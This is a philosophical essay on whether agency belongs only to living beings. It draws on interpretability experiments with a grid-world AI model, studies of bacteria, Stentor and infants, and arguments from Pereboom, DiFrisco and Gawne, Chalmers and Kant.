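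In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key. It reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model picked up the key in only 17% of runs. This roughly meets Kenton and colleagues' criterion, though the researchers were not testing it, because the model mostly stopped fetching the key once doing so achieved nothing. Still, 75% of its mistaken moves on these grids went towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned during training that keys are useful in games.

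They also trained small networks to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. These networks identified around 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best available on the reconstructed grid. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% would have been correct on the reconstructed one. This suggests that the model sometimes pursued the goal sensibly but was wrong about where things were.

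This is evidence that the model represents its surroundings, which is List and Pettit's first condition, but weaker evidence that those representations guide what it does. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed map. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity, its choices changed only if they altered every layer of the network at once. They say they have not established a causal link.

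### Whether the criteria let in too much

Someone who restricts agency may reply that the criteria are flawed if they count thermostats or table-top robots as agents. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), makes an objection of this kind to Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who count anything that initiates a change in its environment as an agent and accept that a human being does not differ from an earthquake by this definition. Van Lier objects that "agent" is then no more informative than "cause".

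This objection works against Floridi and Sanders but less well against the other accounts. An earthquake has no target state and would not adapt if shaking the ground had different effects. We also gain nothing by predicting it as if it had beliefs. The other accounts do count some very simple things as agents, but their defenders can say that these are agents only to a very small degree. Calling a thermostat an agent sounds much less absurd if we mean only that it keeps a room at a certain temperature than if we imagine that it has everything a person has.

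Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, argue that being an agent differs in kind, not just in degree, from having some agent-like qualities, because we treat agents differently. We rely on machines but do not trust them, and people who live with a cat that likes pushing things off tables learn not to leave mugs out. They think some things are up to the cat, whereas it isn't up to a Mars rover whether it explores. They test for agency by asking whether a system's actions and the goals it forms depend on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, as well as on its abilities and surroundings. They concluded that the language models of the time did not pass.

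How we treat things doesn't clearly support a sharp line, because trust also comes in degrees. Parents may trust a ten-year-old with the house keys but not the car. Even if van Lier and Muñoz-Gil are right, their threshold doesn't restrict agency to living or conscious beings. They deliberately leave life and consciousness out of their model, and they suggest ways someone might build an artificial agent.

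Agency could come in degrees and still be entirely absent from thermostats, as it is from stones. Dung has to set a threshold somewhere between the bacterium and the pocket calculator, and a critic could set it higher.

### Real agency and as-if agency

The other objection is that these criteria identify only things that behave *as if* they were agents. Laukyte more or less accepts this about artificial agents. She says we can explain a thermostat's behaviour as if it were rational without implying that it wants anything. But if the criteria show only that something behaves as if it were an agent, they don't conflict with the claim that only living things, or only animals, really act.

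Dennett denied that he was describing a mere pretence. According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, he held that belief is perfectly objective but that we can discern it only by adopting the intentional stance. Dung takes a similar view of minimal goal-directedness. We might compare a threat in chess. A list of the exact positions and weights of the pieces includes no threats, and someone who doesn't know the game can't see them. But whether white's queen is under attack doesn't depend on what anybody thinks.

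This reply shows that there can be objective patterns that we notice only when we think in terms of goals, but not that every such pattern amounts to agency. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone might say to it. It would need too many replies for anyone to build it, but we could predict it as well as we predict an intelligent person. Yet it seems wrong to say that it thinks about its answers, which counts against criteria based only on behaviour. List and Pettit have a better answer, because they can say that the machine does not process representations and motivations in the way they require.

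That answer works by naming something that Block's machine lacks. Defenders of these accounts ask their opponents to do the same if they deny that a robot acts even though it represents its surroundings, has goals, makes plans, and adapts when its actions have new effects.

Some opponents can name a feature that they think is missing. Jaeger would say that the robot doesn't make and maintain itself, and Steward would say that it has no power to refrain. Dai describes a view on which agents decide according to their own internal desires, which she thinks rules out AI. But anyone who names such a feature also has to explain why acting requires it, not just point out that familiar agents have it. Dai's example is the hardest to apply, because training also gives a model internal dispositions, and we need some way to tell whether they are its own.

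Opponents who can't name a feature the robot lacks could still be right. People could tell gold from fool's gold long before they knew any chemistry. But they could also test their judgment, since gold is heavier and bends where fool's gold shatters. Someone who says the robot lacks real agency, but can't say what is missing or how we could detect its absence, has given us much less reason to believe the claim.

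## What experiments and observation can decide

Only some versions of the claim that agency is restricted would let us detect its absence. If agents have a power that adds something to ordinary physical causes, their bodies should sometimes move in ways that physics does not predict. If agency belongs to all organisms and nothing else, biologists should be able to find something that organisms do and other things don't. But some versions make exactly the same predictions as their rivals, so no experiment could favour them.

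### Ten thousand choices

Derk Pereboom accepts that agent causation is coherent, but argues that what we observe counts against it. According to *Precis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, he thinks it might supply the control that moral responsibility requires, although we cannot reconcile it with our best physical theories.

Suppose that in a certain kind of situation, the laws of physics give a probability of 0.3 to the brain events that would raise a woman's arm. If she is in that situation 10,000 times, her arm should go up about 3,000 times. The total will vary by chance, and its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies, is:

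√(10,000 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 46

About 95% of the time, the total will fall within two standard deviations of 3,000, or between roughly 2,908 and 3,092. If her arm went up 3,200 times, the total would be more than four standard deviations above 3,000. Chance alone would produce a total that high less than once in 100,000 repetitions of the whole experiment. We would have good evidence that something was at work besides the physical causes we had taken into account.

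Now suppose that the total is always close to 3,000. If the woman herself settles whether her arm goes up, and the laws do not constrain her choice, it is hard to see why she would raise it as often as physics predicts. She could have done so 5,000 times, or 50. Pereboom calls such a match a wild coincidence. The match would be even stranger if the laws were deterministic, because her free choices would then have to agree with them every time.

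A believer in agent causation can reply that free choices do change the frequencies. This claim is testable, but Pereboom says that we have no evidence for it. Nobody has done the experiment with 10,000 choices, and nobody can calculate from physics how likely a particular brain is to raise an arm. Small departures would also be easy to miss. In 100 trials the standard deviation is about 4.6, so 32 raised arms instead of 30 would be well within chance variation. The evidence against departures is indirect. Physicists have tested their laws very precisely outside the brain, and neuroscientists who record from neurons have not found electrical currents that break those laws. This is strong evidence against large departures but weaker evidence against small ones.

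### Explaining the match

Other believers in agent causation accept that the frequencies match but deny that this is a coincidence. On Randolph Clarke's 2003 theory, a law of nature ensures that the agent and her reasons jointly cause each free action. The probability of 0.3 would then already include her contribution, so she could not depart from it. This answers Pereboom. But we would expect about 3,000 raised arms whether or not she contributed anything, so counting them could never show that she did.

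Some defenders reply that the probability does not stay at 0.3, because a brain's readiness to produce a movement fluctuates and what a person does on one occasion affects what she is likely to do on the next. That is surely true, but it doesn't remove the problem by itself. If the probability is 0.2 on half of the occasions and 0.4 on the other half, physics still predicts about 3,000 raised arms, with a standard deviation of about 45. The reply helps only if the woman changes the probabilities in ways that no physical law covers, in which case her brain departs from the laws after all.

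One could also object that we have no basis for assigning any probability to free choices matching the laws, so we can't call the match improbable. This standard seems too strict. If a stranger correctly predicted 100 spins of a roulette wheel, we would look for an explanation without first working out in what proportion of possible universes this happens.

In *Taming Pereboom's Wild Coincidences*, Müller (2023) concludes that Pereboom's argument is valid for deterministic laws but fails for statistical ones. A statistical law leaves each choice open, since an agent's raising her arm and her keeping it down are both compatible with a probability of 0.3. But that doesn't explain why the totals over 10,000 choices should match that probability.

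Whether the match is surprising depends on where the 0.3 comes from. If researchers got it by counting how often people in that situation raise their arms, the match is no surprise, because the number describes people's choices. Similarly, insurance companies can predict quite accurately how many drivers will have an accident next year, but the statistics don't control the drivers. A match would be much more puzzling if physicists had calculated the 0.3 from laws tested only on matter outside brains. They can't yet do that calculation, so nobody has observed the coincidence that Pereboom describes. We have reason to expect it only if we already think that the laws of physics hold inside the brain as they do elsewhere. That assumption is reasonable, but people who believe in an additional power deny it.

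Evidence that some brain events are random would not decide the question either. Moore, in *Libertarian Free Will and the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection*, points out that random neural processes also occur in squid and in neurons kept alive in a dish, and a dish of neurons presumably makes no free choices. Randomness in the brain would leave room for agents to settle what happens, as Steward's theory requires, but it would not show that they do.

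### Testing a whole organism

Claims about agency in biology usually concern organisms far simpler than people. In *Biological agency* (2025), James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne criticise biologists who say that an organism as a whole controls its parts in pursuit of its goals, and that neither mechanisms nor natural selection explain this. DiFrisco and Gawne argue that no experiment could test such a claim.

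Biologists find out what causes what by changing one thing and seeing what else changes. To test whether a whole yeast cell controls its parts, they would have to change the cell without changing any of its parts. They can crush the cell, move it or put it under pressure, but each of these also affects the cell's parts and many processes at once. When biologists look for what controls something an organism does, they often find that it is a part of the organism. In mammals, for example, a small group of neurons largely controls the daily rhythm of sleeping and waking.

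DiFrisco and Gawne accept that higher levels of organisation can affect lower ones. For example, the voltage across a neuron's membrane affects whether the membrane's channels open, and open channels let charged particles through, which changes the voltage. Biologists can study this influence in the usual way, by setting the voltage and watching the channels. DiFrisco and Gawne say we would learn nothing more by adding that the voltage has agency.

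An experiment can't separate a whole from its parts, but this doesn't show that only parts are causes. Nobody can heat a gas without changing how its molecules move, yet the temperature of the gas explains why a balloon expands. Experimenters can also change a state of a whole animal in several ways. For example, they can make a rat less hungry by feeding it, putting food directly into its stomach or giving it a hormone. If the rat then searches less for food in every case, its reduced hunger explains this better than any one of these changes. Such an experiment can support the claim that states of the whole animal matter, but it can't show that the animal has a basic power, because hunger may consist in events in the rat's body.

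DiFrisco and Gawne also discuss the claim that bacteria make choices. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* uses glucose first, but it can live on lactose when glucose is scarce. A cluster of genes called the lac operon then switches on, and the cell makes the proteins it needs to take in and digest lactose. One of these proteins pumps lactose into the cell, and more lactose keeps the genes switched on, so the cell tends to stay in whichever state it is in.

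Ertugrul Ozbudak and colleagues demonstrated this in 2004 with a chemical that switches the genes on as lactose does but that the bacteria can't digest. Cells that started "off" needed a concentration above about 30 micromolar to switch on, but cells that started "on" stayed on until it fell below about 3 micromolar. Between these values, genetically identical cells in the same liquid could be in different states because of their histories.

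Multistability, the capacity to settle into more than one stable state under the same conditions, does not require life. A thin layer of oil heated from below starts to circulate in a pattern of convection cells. The same layer can settle into different patterns, depending on how it started and on small disturbances. DiFrisco and Gawne conclude that if switching between stable states makes a bacterium an agent, it is hard to deny agency to the oil.

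The comparison shows that switching between states is not enough for agency, but it doesn't rule out that bacteria are agents. A defender of the organisational account would add that the bacterium makes the proteins that do the switching and that the switch helps keep it alive. Neither is true of the oil. DiFrisco and Gawne would reply that natural selection explains why the bacterium has such a useful switch. That is probably correct, but explaining how bacteria came to have the switch doesn't settle whether using it counts as acting.

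### Which goal an animal has

We cannot see an animal's goal, so we have to infer it from what the animal does. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, says that the goal of a process is "heavily underdetermined by the process’s actual behavior", meaning that the same behavior fits several incompatible hypotheses about the goal. Suppose we define a goal as any state that something reliably reaches from different starting points and despite disturbances. DiFrisco and Gawne point out that animals reliably die, whatever we do to them, and tend to end up in contact with the ground. By this definition, both would be goals, but nobody thinks they are.

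We could instead define a goal as a state that is good for the organism. DiFrisco and Gawne reply with the example of the antechinus, a small marsupial whose males mate so frantically that they become anaemic, bleed internally and die soon after the breeding season. Males that researchers kept from mating lived longer. Mating is therefore a mistake if the standard is survival, though it may be a success if the standard is offspring. DiFrisco and Gawne say that we can decide whether the behaviour is adaptive only by counting offspring, which measures the effects of natural selection. They conclude that agency has nothing left to explain, because all goal-directedness is either adaptation, which natural selection explains, or the pursuit of goals that an animal represents in its mind.

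Experiments can rule out some candidate goals. Some plankton swim up and down over the course of a day, which might keep them either in constant light or in water with a constant supply of oxygen. If a researcher shines an artificial light on them and they move to keep the brightness constant, they are responding to light. Okasha adds that the plankton probably benefit by avoiding predators, rather than from the light itself. The experiment shows what the plankton respond to, but someone who thinks they have no goals at all can accept the result.

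A better test is to see what an animal does when an outcome loses its value, and Okasha discusses a version that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson uses. In a 1982 experiment, Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. He then made some of them ill after they had eaten the pellets, which put them off the taste. Finally, he let all the rats press the lever again but gave them no pellets. Among rats that had earned 100 pellets during training, those that now disliked the pellets pressed less than the others. Among rats that had earned 500, the dislike made little difference. The rats seem to have pressed the lever at first to get something they wanted, and later out of habit.

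DiFrisco and Gawne say that attributing a goal to a system explains something only if we can link the goal to a detectable feature of the system other than the outcomes of its behaviour. They think we can do this for goals unrelated to reproductive success only when we can ask the subject about its mental states. But Adams could find out whether a rat still wanted the pellets by offering it some, so he did not have to infer its goal from the lever pressing he wanted to explain. So we can test claims about an animal's goal without asking it anything. If we accept that pressing a lever to get food is acting, the result favours Frankfurt over Davidson on whether animals act. It does not show that a rat has a power to refrain that could not be explained in terms of its brain.

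Tests like this one can also suggest that an animal's abilities are simpler than they seemed. Okasha reports experiments suggesting that the spider *Portia*, which Steward uses as an example of an animal that plans its detours, follows a simple rule based on the horizontal lines it can see, and that this rule leads it along the most direct route. If so, Steward has less evidence that *Portia* plans its route, although the spider may still guide its own legs.

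### A cell that changes its response

*Stentor roeselii* is a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond organism that anchors itself to algae and other surfaces and sweeps food into its mouth with tiny hairs. Early in the twentieth century, the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings squirted coloured powder at some of these cells. He reported that a cell might first bend away, then reverse the beating of its hairs, then contract towards its anchor, and finally let go and swim off. Researchers failed to repeat his result in 1967, but they had used a different species that swims more readily.

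Joseph Dexter, Sudhakaran Prabakaran and Jeremy Gunawardena repeated the experiment in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote* (2019). They used the right species, squirted tiny plastic beads at the cells and filmed the responses. The cells varied, and not all of them showed every response, but they tended to bend and to reverse their hairs before contracting, and to contract before letting go. When more beads arrived after a contraction, the results were consistent with an even chance that the cell would contract again or let go. At those odds, about one cell in eight would contract at least three more times before letting go.

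This is good evidence that a cell with no nervous system can respond to the same irritation in several ways, and that its response depends partly on what it has already done. Anyone who thinks acting requires no more than this should count *Stentor* as an agent. But a car alarm can be built to chirp at the first knock and sound a siren at the third, and few people would say it acts.

The coin toss also doesn't show that the cell has a two-way power. Chance collisions between molecules inside the cell could determine whether it contracts or lets go, much as radioactive decay determined which way the robot vacuum cleaner turned. If the odds had been 80 to 20, we would learn more about the cell's mechanism, but that would not help us decide whether the cell settles anything for itself.

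The experiment therefore bears on the restriction claim only if we add a premise about which capacities are enough for acting. Burge, who counts a swimming paramecium as an agent, would probably count *Stentor* as one too. Steward could accept all of Dexter and colleagues' findings and still deny that the cell acts.

### Agency as something to explain

In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, the science writer Philip Ball says that agency is a property biologists should explain, and that DiFrisco and Gawne mistake it for a rival theory of why organisms behave as they do. He compares agency to photosynthesis. We can describe photosynthesis as a series of molecular events, in which light frees electrons and plants split water, but nobody concludes that photosynthesis isn't real or that biologists should stop using the word. Melting is likewise a real change in ice, even though it consists in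 thermal motion breaking the bonds between molecules.

Ball also denies that natural selection alone can explain how animals behave. Hares have evolved to run from foxes, but we can't tell from this when a particular hare will turn, or whether it will hide. A hungry fox may ignore a hare because it is tired or has to look after its young. Whatever the fox does, we can credit the behaviour to some adaptive tendency, so he thinks that adaptation by itself predicts nothing about the chase. A theory of agency would explain how animals combine what they sense, what they remember and their current state when they decide what to do.

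This seems a good reply to the charge that agency is unreal. It also concedes a lot, because if agency is like photosynthesis, it consists in mechanisms and is not basic. Biologists can say what all cases of photosynthesis have in common, but Ball says researchers still have to develop a theory of agency. Until they do, we can't be sure that a fox's hunting and a bacterium's swimming are examples of the same property.

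Ball says that a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, pursues a bacterium just as a fox pursues a hare, though by much simpler means. But as far as biologists know, phages cannot swim, and they drift until they happen to bump into a bacterium. A researcher could check this by filming many phages and seeing whether they turn when a nearby bacterium does. Observation can therefore show whether one thing is pursuing another, at least in the sense of adjusting its path to its target. It could also show this of nonliving things. Ball says that if inorganic particles chased and avoided one another in complicated ways, we would be right to call them goal-directed and to look for the feedback responsible, and he adds that they might be programmed nanobots.

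### What would make it a hypothesis

The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work DiFrisco and Gawne criticise, told Quanta Magazine that there is nothing "spooky" about agency. She considers it a testable hypothesis that agency is widespread. With Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh, she defines biological agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating its structures and activities in response to the conditions it meets.

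We can test whether an organism adjusts to its conditions in useful ways. For example, a biologist can grow genetically identical plants in sun and shade and see whether they produce different leaves that suit each place. But DiFrisco and Gawne expect the same result as Sultan, so this experiment can't decide between them. Okasha says that "agency" is often no more than a fancy synonym for plasticity, the ability to respond differently to different conditions, which biologists have long recognised. If Sultan's hypothesis is only that organisms are plastic in useful ways, it is true and undisputed. If she means that their agency explains something that mechanisms and natural selection do not, she needs an example where the two explanations lead us to expect different results.

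Evidence from evolution may not settle the question. An animal that tries an unfamiliar food, or moves to a new habitat, changes which traits will help its descendants survive. Biologists call this behavioural drive. If it is common, changes in behaviour should often come before the genetic changes that suit them, and researchers could look for that order in populations that have recently changed their diet. Finding it would show that what organisms do can influence how they evolve. However, DiFrisco and Gawne could accept this too, since natural selection may have produced animals that explore.

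Henry Potter wants to turn agency into a scientific concept by developing "empirical indicators for measuring different dimensions" of it. In Potter (2025), *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, he defends eight criteria for a natural form of agent causation. He first published these criteria with Kevin Mitchell in 2022. They include persisting over time, starting activity from within, working as an integrated whole, and having a history that affects current behavior. Researchers can test for several of them. To test for the effect of history, they could give two genetically identical animals different experiences and then compare how the animals respond to the same stimulus.

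Potter thinks that agency comes in degrees and that agents don't need to break any physical laws. Some biologists claim that an embryo purposively controls its own development, but he argues that this claim, if meant literally, is not well supported by the evidence. So someone can believe that organisms are agents and still reject some claims about their agency because the evidence is weak.

We could use his indicators to measure how much of each feature a system has, but not to establish that these are the right features. Adding self-production to the list will exclude most machines, so two people who agree about every measurement may still disagree about whether those machines are agents.

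Michael Levin takes the more practical view that we should find out by experiment how much agency a system has. In work from 2022, he suggests trying different ways of controlling it. To change what a clock does, we have to alter its parts, but we can control a thermostat by changing its target temperature. We can train a dog with rewards and give a person reasons. In his view, the more we can change what a system does without interfering with the details of how it works, the more agency it has. We therefore shouldn't decide in advance that cells or machines have none.

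Levin's group has applied the idea to flatworms, which can regrow a head or a tail after being cut. In 2017 Fallon Durant and colleagues briefly exposed pieces of flatworm to a chemical that disrupts electrical communication between cells. About a quarter of the pieces grew into worms with a head at each end. Most of the others looked normal, but when the researchers cut these again in plain water, about a quarter of the new pieces grew two heads. The treatment had made a lasting change to what the worms would regrow, even in the worms that looked normal, without changing their genes.

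This supports Levin's claim that it can be useful to treat tissue as having a target that we can reset. But we can reset a thermostat too, so the result places the tissue at least as high as a thermostat on his scale and doesn't show that it acts in any stronger sense than a thermostat does. Levin accepts that very simple things may have a little agency. Someone who doesn't accept this would say that his scale measures how best to control a system, not how much agency it has.

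### Claims that predict nothing distinctive

A version of the restriction claim can sound empirical and still predict nothing that its rivals don't. We can check this by supposing that the claim is false and its most plausible rival is true, and asking what anyone would observe differently. In the table, we apply this test to some of the versions discussed so far.

| Version | Most plausible rival | What would differ |
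|---|---|---|
| Free agents change physical probabilities | Physical causes account for all movements | How often people make certain movements |
| Animals settle what the past and the laws leave open (Steward) | An animal's state and surroundings determine what it does | Whether a cat in exactly the same state could do something else |
| Agents and events always cause free actions together (Clarke's theory of 2003) | Events alone cause them, with the same probabilities | Nothing |
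| Only God acts (Malebranche) | Created things have powers that follow the same regularities | Nothing |
| Only self-maintaining things act | Anything that pursues a goal flexibly acts | Nothing about how anything behaves |

Steward's version makes a prediction that can't be tested directly, because nobody can put a cat back into exactly the same state. But better physical theories could provide indirect evidence.

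Biologists can find out whether a robot maintains itself, but not whether something must maintain itself to act. People who disagree about that requirement can agree completely about the robot's behavior and internal workings, and still disagree about whether it acts.

Okasha considers whether there is an objective difference between behaviour that really comes from beliefs and desires and behaviour that merely looks in every respect as if it did. By definition, no experiment on behaviour can detect such a difference, so research on animals cannot tell us whether it exists, and Okasha leaves that question to philosophers. Neuroscientists could, however, investigate the claim that real desires require a particular kind of representation in the brain.

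Another warning sign is an explanation that would fit whatever happened. DiFrisco and Gawne give the example of saying that a wound healed because the organism has agency and pursues the goal of healing. This doesn't help us predict which wounds will fail to heal or grow into tumours. Biologists who study the signals between cells can at least try to predict this. Ball makes a similar complaint about adaptation, which is fair when "adaptation" is the whole explanation. Evolutionary biologists usually offer more, such as a prediction about which of two behaviours will leave more offspring.

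It also helps to ask defenders of the restriction in advance what would change their minds. If a machine built its own hardware to its own specifications, for example, Jaeger could not consistently deny that it was an agent merely because engineers had started it off. If a defender adds a new requirement each time a machine meets the old ones, building such machines does not test the claim.

A claim can be true even if it makes no distinctive predictions. The theory that the woman's acting consists entirely in events fits the count of raised arms no better than Clarke's does, but it requires one kind of cause instead of two. That is a reason to prefer it if everything else is equal, but the reason doesn't come from observation.

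## Whether the disagreement is about facts, words or starting assumptions

When two theories of agency predict the same observations, we have to choose between them on other grounds. Many people start from the conviction that a cat acts and a stone doesn't. Psychologists have studied what produces such convictions.

### Bullying triangles and boxes with goals

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed 34 women students a film of about two and a half minutes in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked the students to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she once called the large triangle "he". All the others described living things, mostly people, but birds in two cases. Nineteen told a connected story, such as one about a man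 who plans to meet a woman and finds that she has brought another man.

The researchers told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people. Thirty-five of them used words such as "aggressive" or "bully" for the large triangle, and half said that two men were fighting over a woman. A third group of 44 watched the film in reverse. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more.

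In the first group, everyone except the student who wrote about geometry described the shapes as moving the door, and nobody described the door as moving the shapes. The viewers divided the objects on the screen into some that act and some that are only moved, but none of them acted. The shapes were cardboard cut-outs that the researchers had shifted by hand between exposures.

People talk about cartoon characters in the same way, so this doesn't show that the viewers believed triangles can act. Heider and Simmel had also planned the film as a series of scenes, including a fight and a chase.

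Infants are less likely to be following the conventions of storytelling. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) reported that one-year-olds seem to attribute goals to a moving circle. The infants watched a small circle repeatedly jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle, until they lost interest. After the researchers removed the rectangle, the infants looked longer when the small circle kept jumping than when it went straight to the large one. Novelty can't easily explain this, since the straight path was the new one. The infants seem to have expected the small circle to take the shortest route to its goal.

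Csibra and Gergely (1998) report the same result for nine-month-olds in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*. They argue that infants can form this expectation by considering only the movement, the obstacle and where the movement ends, without crediting the circle with beliefs or desires. Infants responded similarly when the researchers removed cues such as the circle starting to move by itself.

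Even younger infants seem to attribute goals to objects. In *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?*, Luo and Baillargeon (2005) tested whether infants learn about goals from people and only later apply the idea to other things. They showed five-month-olds a self-propelled box that kept going to one of two objects. After the objects swapped places, the infants looked longer if the box went to the object it had not gone to before. So five-month-olds, the youngest infants known at the time to attribute goals to people, attributed them to a box too. In *Young Infants’ Reasoning About Physical Events Involving Inert and Self-Propelled Objects*, Luo, Kaufman and Baillargeon (2009) found that infants of about this age were surprised when an inert box reversed direction by itself, but not when a self-propelled box did.

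Researchers infer this from how long infants look, and an infant can look longer at something for many reasons. But several experiments with different displays suggest the same conclusion.

Adults see purposes in nature more readily when they have to answer quickly. In 2009 Deborah Kelemen and Evelyn Rosset asked students to judge statements such as the claim that the sun makes light so that plants can photosynthesise. Students who had about three seconds per statement accepted more of them than students who could take their time. Kelemen and other colleagues later found the same effect in professional physical scientists. A hammer has a purpose but does not act, so seeing a purpose in something is not the same as seeing it as an agent. Still, the experiments suggest that even people who know better have to make an effort not to see purposes where there are none.

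### What this does to the intuition

These findings don't refute the intuition that only some beings act, because an ability that makes mistakes can still be right most of the time. People see faces in clouds because they are so good at spotting faces, and most of the faces they see are real.

The findings do weaken one argument for a restriction. Steward cites studies of infants as evidence that people naturally distinguish agents from other things. They probably do, but infants group a self-propelled box and a jumping circle with the agents. Infants seem to respond to whether something starts moving by itself or takes an efficient route, not to whether it is alive, can reason or can refrain from acting. Our earliest way of sorting things is therefore closer to the accounts that count some machines as agents than to any of the restrictions.

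We should also be careful not to conclude that something doesn't act just because it doesn't look as if it does. The tip of a climbing bean sweeps in slow circles until it touches a pole. We notice nothing when we stand next to it, but in a speeded-up film the bean seems to be searching. If our impression depends on the speed of the film, we can conclude little from its absence about plants, or about bacteria, which are too small to see.

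The intuition about stones is more secure, because a stone on a beach doesn't seem to search for anything at any speed. But all the main accounts except Hyman's agree about stones. The psychology largely doesn't undermine the broad intuition that some things act and others don't, but it gives us a reason to distrust it in the disputed cases.

### Arguing without the word "agency"

People who disagree about whether bacteria are agents may only be using the word "agency" differently. *Verbal Disputes* (Chalmers, 2011) describes a way to find out, and opens with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, to its side and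 behind it. Once people have made this distinction, they have nothing left to argue about.

Chalmers's method is to ban the disputed word and its close relatives, then look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the two sides still disagree about and whose truth matters to the original dispute. If we find one, the dispute was not just about words. If we don't, it was probably verbal. The result can vary with who is arguing, because two people can have a verbal dispute about the same sentence that two others dispute on factual grounds.

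We therefore have to ban "agent", "act" and "action" as well as "agency". The table lists what different philosophers could say about the bacterium and the flight-booking program without these words, based on the criteria they defend.

| Defender | Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Program booking a flight |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | No belief about sugar causes its swimming | It has beliefs only if it understands that beliefs can be mistaken |
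| Steward | It doesn't settle anything that the past and the laws of nature leave open | Events in the computer's parts fully explain the booking |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | It makes its own parts and regulates its exchanges to keep itself going | It doesn't make its own parts |
| Dung | It seeks certain states but can't plan | It seeks a certain state and may plan |
| Hyman | It changes the water around it | The computer running it changes other things |

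All five statements about the bacterium could be true together, and so could all five about the program. A follower of Davidson denies that the bacterium is an agent and Barandiaran says it is one, but they may agree about everything it does and how. Adding a criterion doesn't create a conflict either, since Dung could accept whatever result van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's test gives for the program.

Chalmers also suggests replacing a disputed word with two new ones. Suppose a system has *agency-1* if it regulates its exchanges with its surroundings to keep itself going, and *agency-2* if it pursues a goal flexibly. The bacterium has the first and at least a little of the second, while the program has only the second. A biologist can use agency-1 to help explain why a starving bacterium switches to another food, and a programmer can use agency-2 to help explain why the program tries another airline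 when the first flight is full.

Someone may still insist that we don't know which of the two is *really* agency. Chalmers thinks that once people agree about everything else, nothing important depends on this question unless they are interested in the word itself. One could object that "agency", like "gold", may name something that people recognise before they understand it. But then that thing would explain the familiar features of agents, and we could ask what it is without using the word. If agency-1 explained far more of those features than agency-2, this would be a discovery about living things.

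Words can also have practical consequences, as Chalmers points out about laws and contracts. If people call a booking program an agent, they may start to blame the program for a mistaken booking instead of the company that runs it. So it can be worth arguing about how we should use the word, but that is an argument about what would be useful or fair. *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz, 2020) says that the right thing to do with a merely verbal dispute seems to be to declare it over. We can do that with many arguments about bacteria, but not with every argument about agency.

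### What people still disagree about

At least three disagreements would remain if philosophers stopped using the word "agency". The first is whether the past and the laws of nature leave open what a cat does next. Steward says they do, and determinists disagree.

The second question is whether anything can be good or bad for the program itself. Defenders of the organisational account think that only something that keeps itself going has its own standard of success. Others may think the program fails by its own standard whenever it doesn't book the flight. This may still be partly a verbal disagreement, because "bad for it" could mean either that the program is less likely to survive or that it doesn't reach the state it was seeking. But if people distinguish these meanings and still disagree about whether we should care, for the program's sake, when it fails, their disagreement is moral,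 and clearer definitions won't resolve it.

The third disagreement is between philosophers such as O'Connor, who think that a person causes her arm to rise in a way that doesn't consist in events, and reductionists, who think that events do all the causing. They can state this without the word "agency", but they need "cause" or something very like it. If they agree about every event in her brain and about how probable each movement is, they may have no way to say what they disagree about without using "cause".

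Chalmers allows that people can be unable to express a disagreement without the disputed word even when the dispute isn't verbal. If a language had only one moral word, banning it would leave people unable to express their moral disagreements, but they would still have them. He calls a dispute *bedrock* when it is about something real and we can't clarify it in more basic terms. His candidates include disputes about what we ought to do and about whether mice are conscious. He notes that philosophers who reject Hume's view of causation may treat "cause" or "law" as bedrock, and that some theorists of free will may treat "free" the same way.

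Claiming to have reached bedrock would be an easy way to end any argument, but Chalmers says the claim is rarely plausible. Nobody would believe it about a dispute over whether something is a car. One sign of a bedrock concept is that it keeps turning up in analyses of other concepts but resists analysis itself. The concept of acting shows this sign to some extent. Philosophers who tried to say which mental causes lead to action "in the right way" had trouble excluding the frightened climber without mentioning something that he did.

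But a bedrock concept doesn't have to stand for something fundamental. Chalmers gives the example of materialists who think the concept of consciousness can't be explained in other terms, but that consciousness itself is nothing over and above the physical. So even if O'Connor and the reductionists are disagreeing about a bedrock concept, it doesn't follow that O'Connor is right.

### Kant on judging organisms

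Some questions about agency may also have answers we can never know. Immanuel Kant held a view of this kind about purposes in living things in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790).

Kant compared an organism with a watch. One wheel of a watch moves another but doesn't make or repair it. But a tree produces its leaves, and the leaves keep it alive. Each part of an organism seems to exist both because of the other parts and for their sake. This idea is close to organisational closure, and some defenders of the organisational account trace their ideas to Kant.

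Kant thought that we couldn't understand an organism through mechanical laws alone, because we explain a mechanism by working out what the whole will do from its parts. In an organism, the whole also seems to determine the parts. The only model we have for this is design, as when an architect's idea of a house determines where the bricks go, but we have no evidence that anybody designed organisms. He concluded that we must investigate them *as if* they had purposes, without claiming to know that they do. An anatomist who finds an unfamiliar organ should ask what it is for, because this is how she will learn how it works. Kant called such a principle regulative, meaning that it guides our inquiries but doesn't describe the things we study.

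If he was right, we must describe a bacterium as seeking sugar in order to study it, but we can't find out whether it really has that purpose. The difference between organisms and stones would then partly reflect the limits of our understanding. It would also depend on the things themselves, since something about trees that most stones lack makes us judge them as having purposes.

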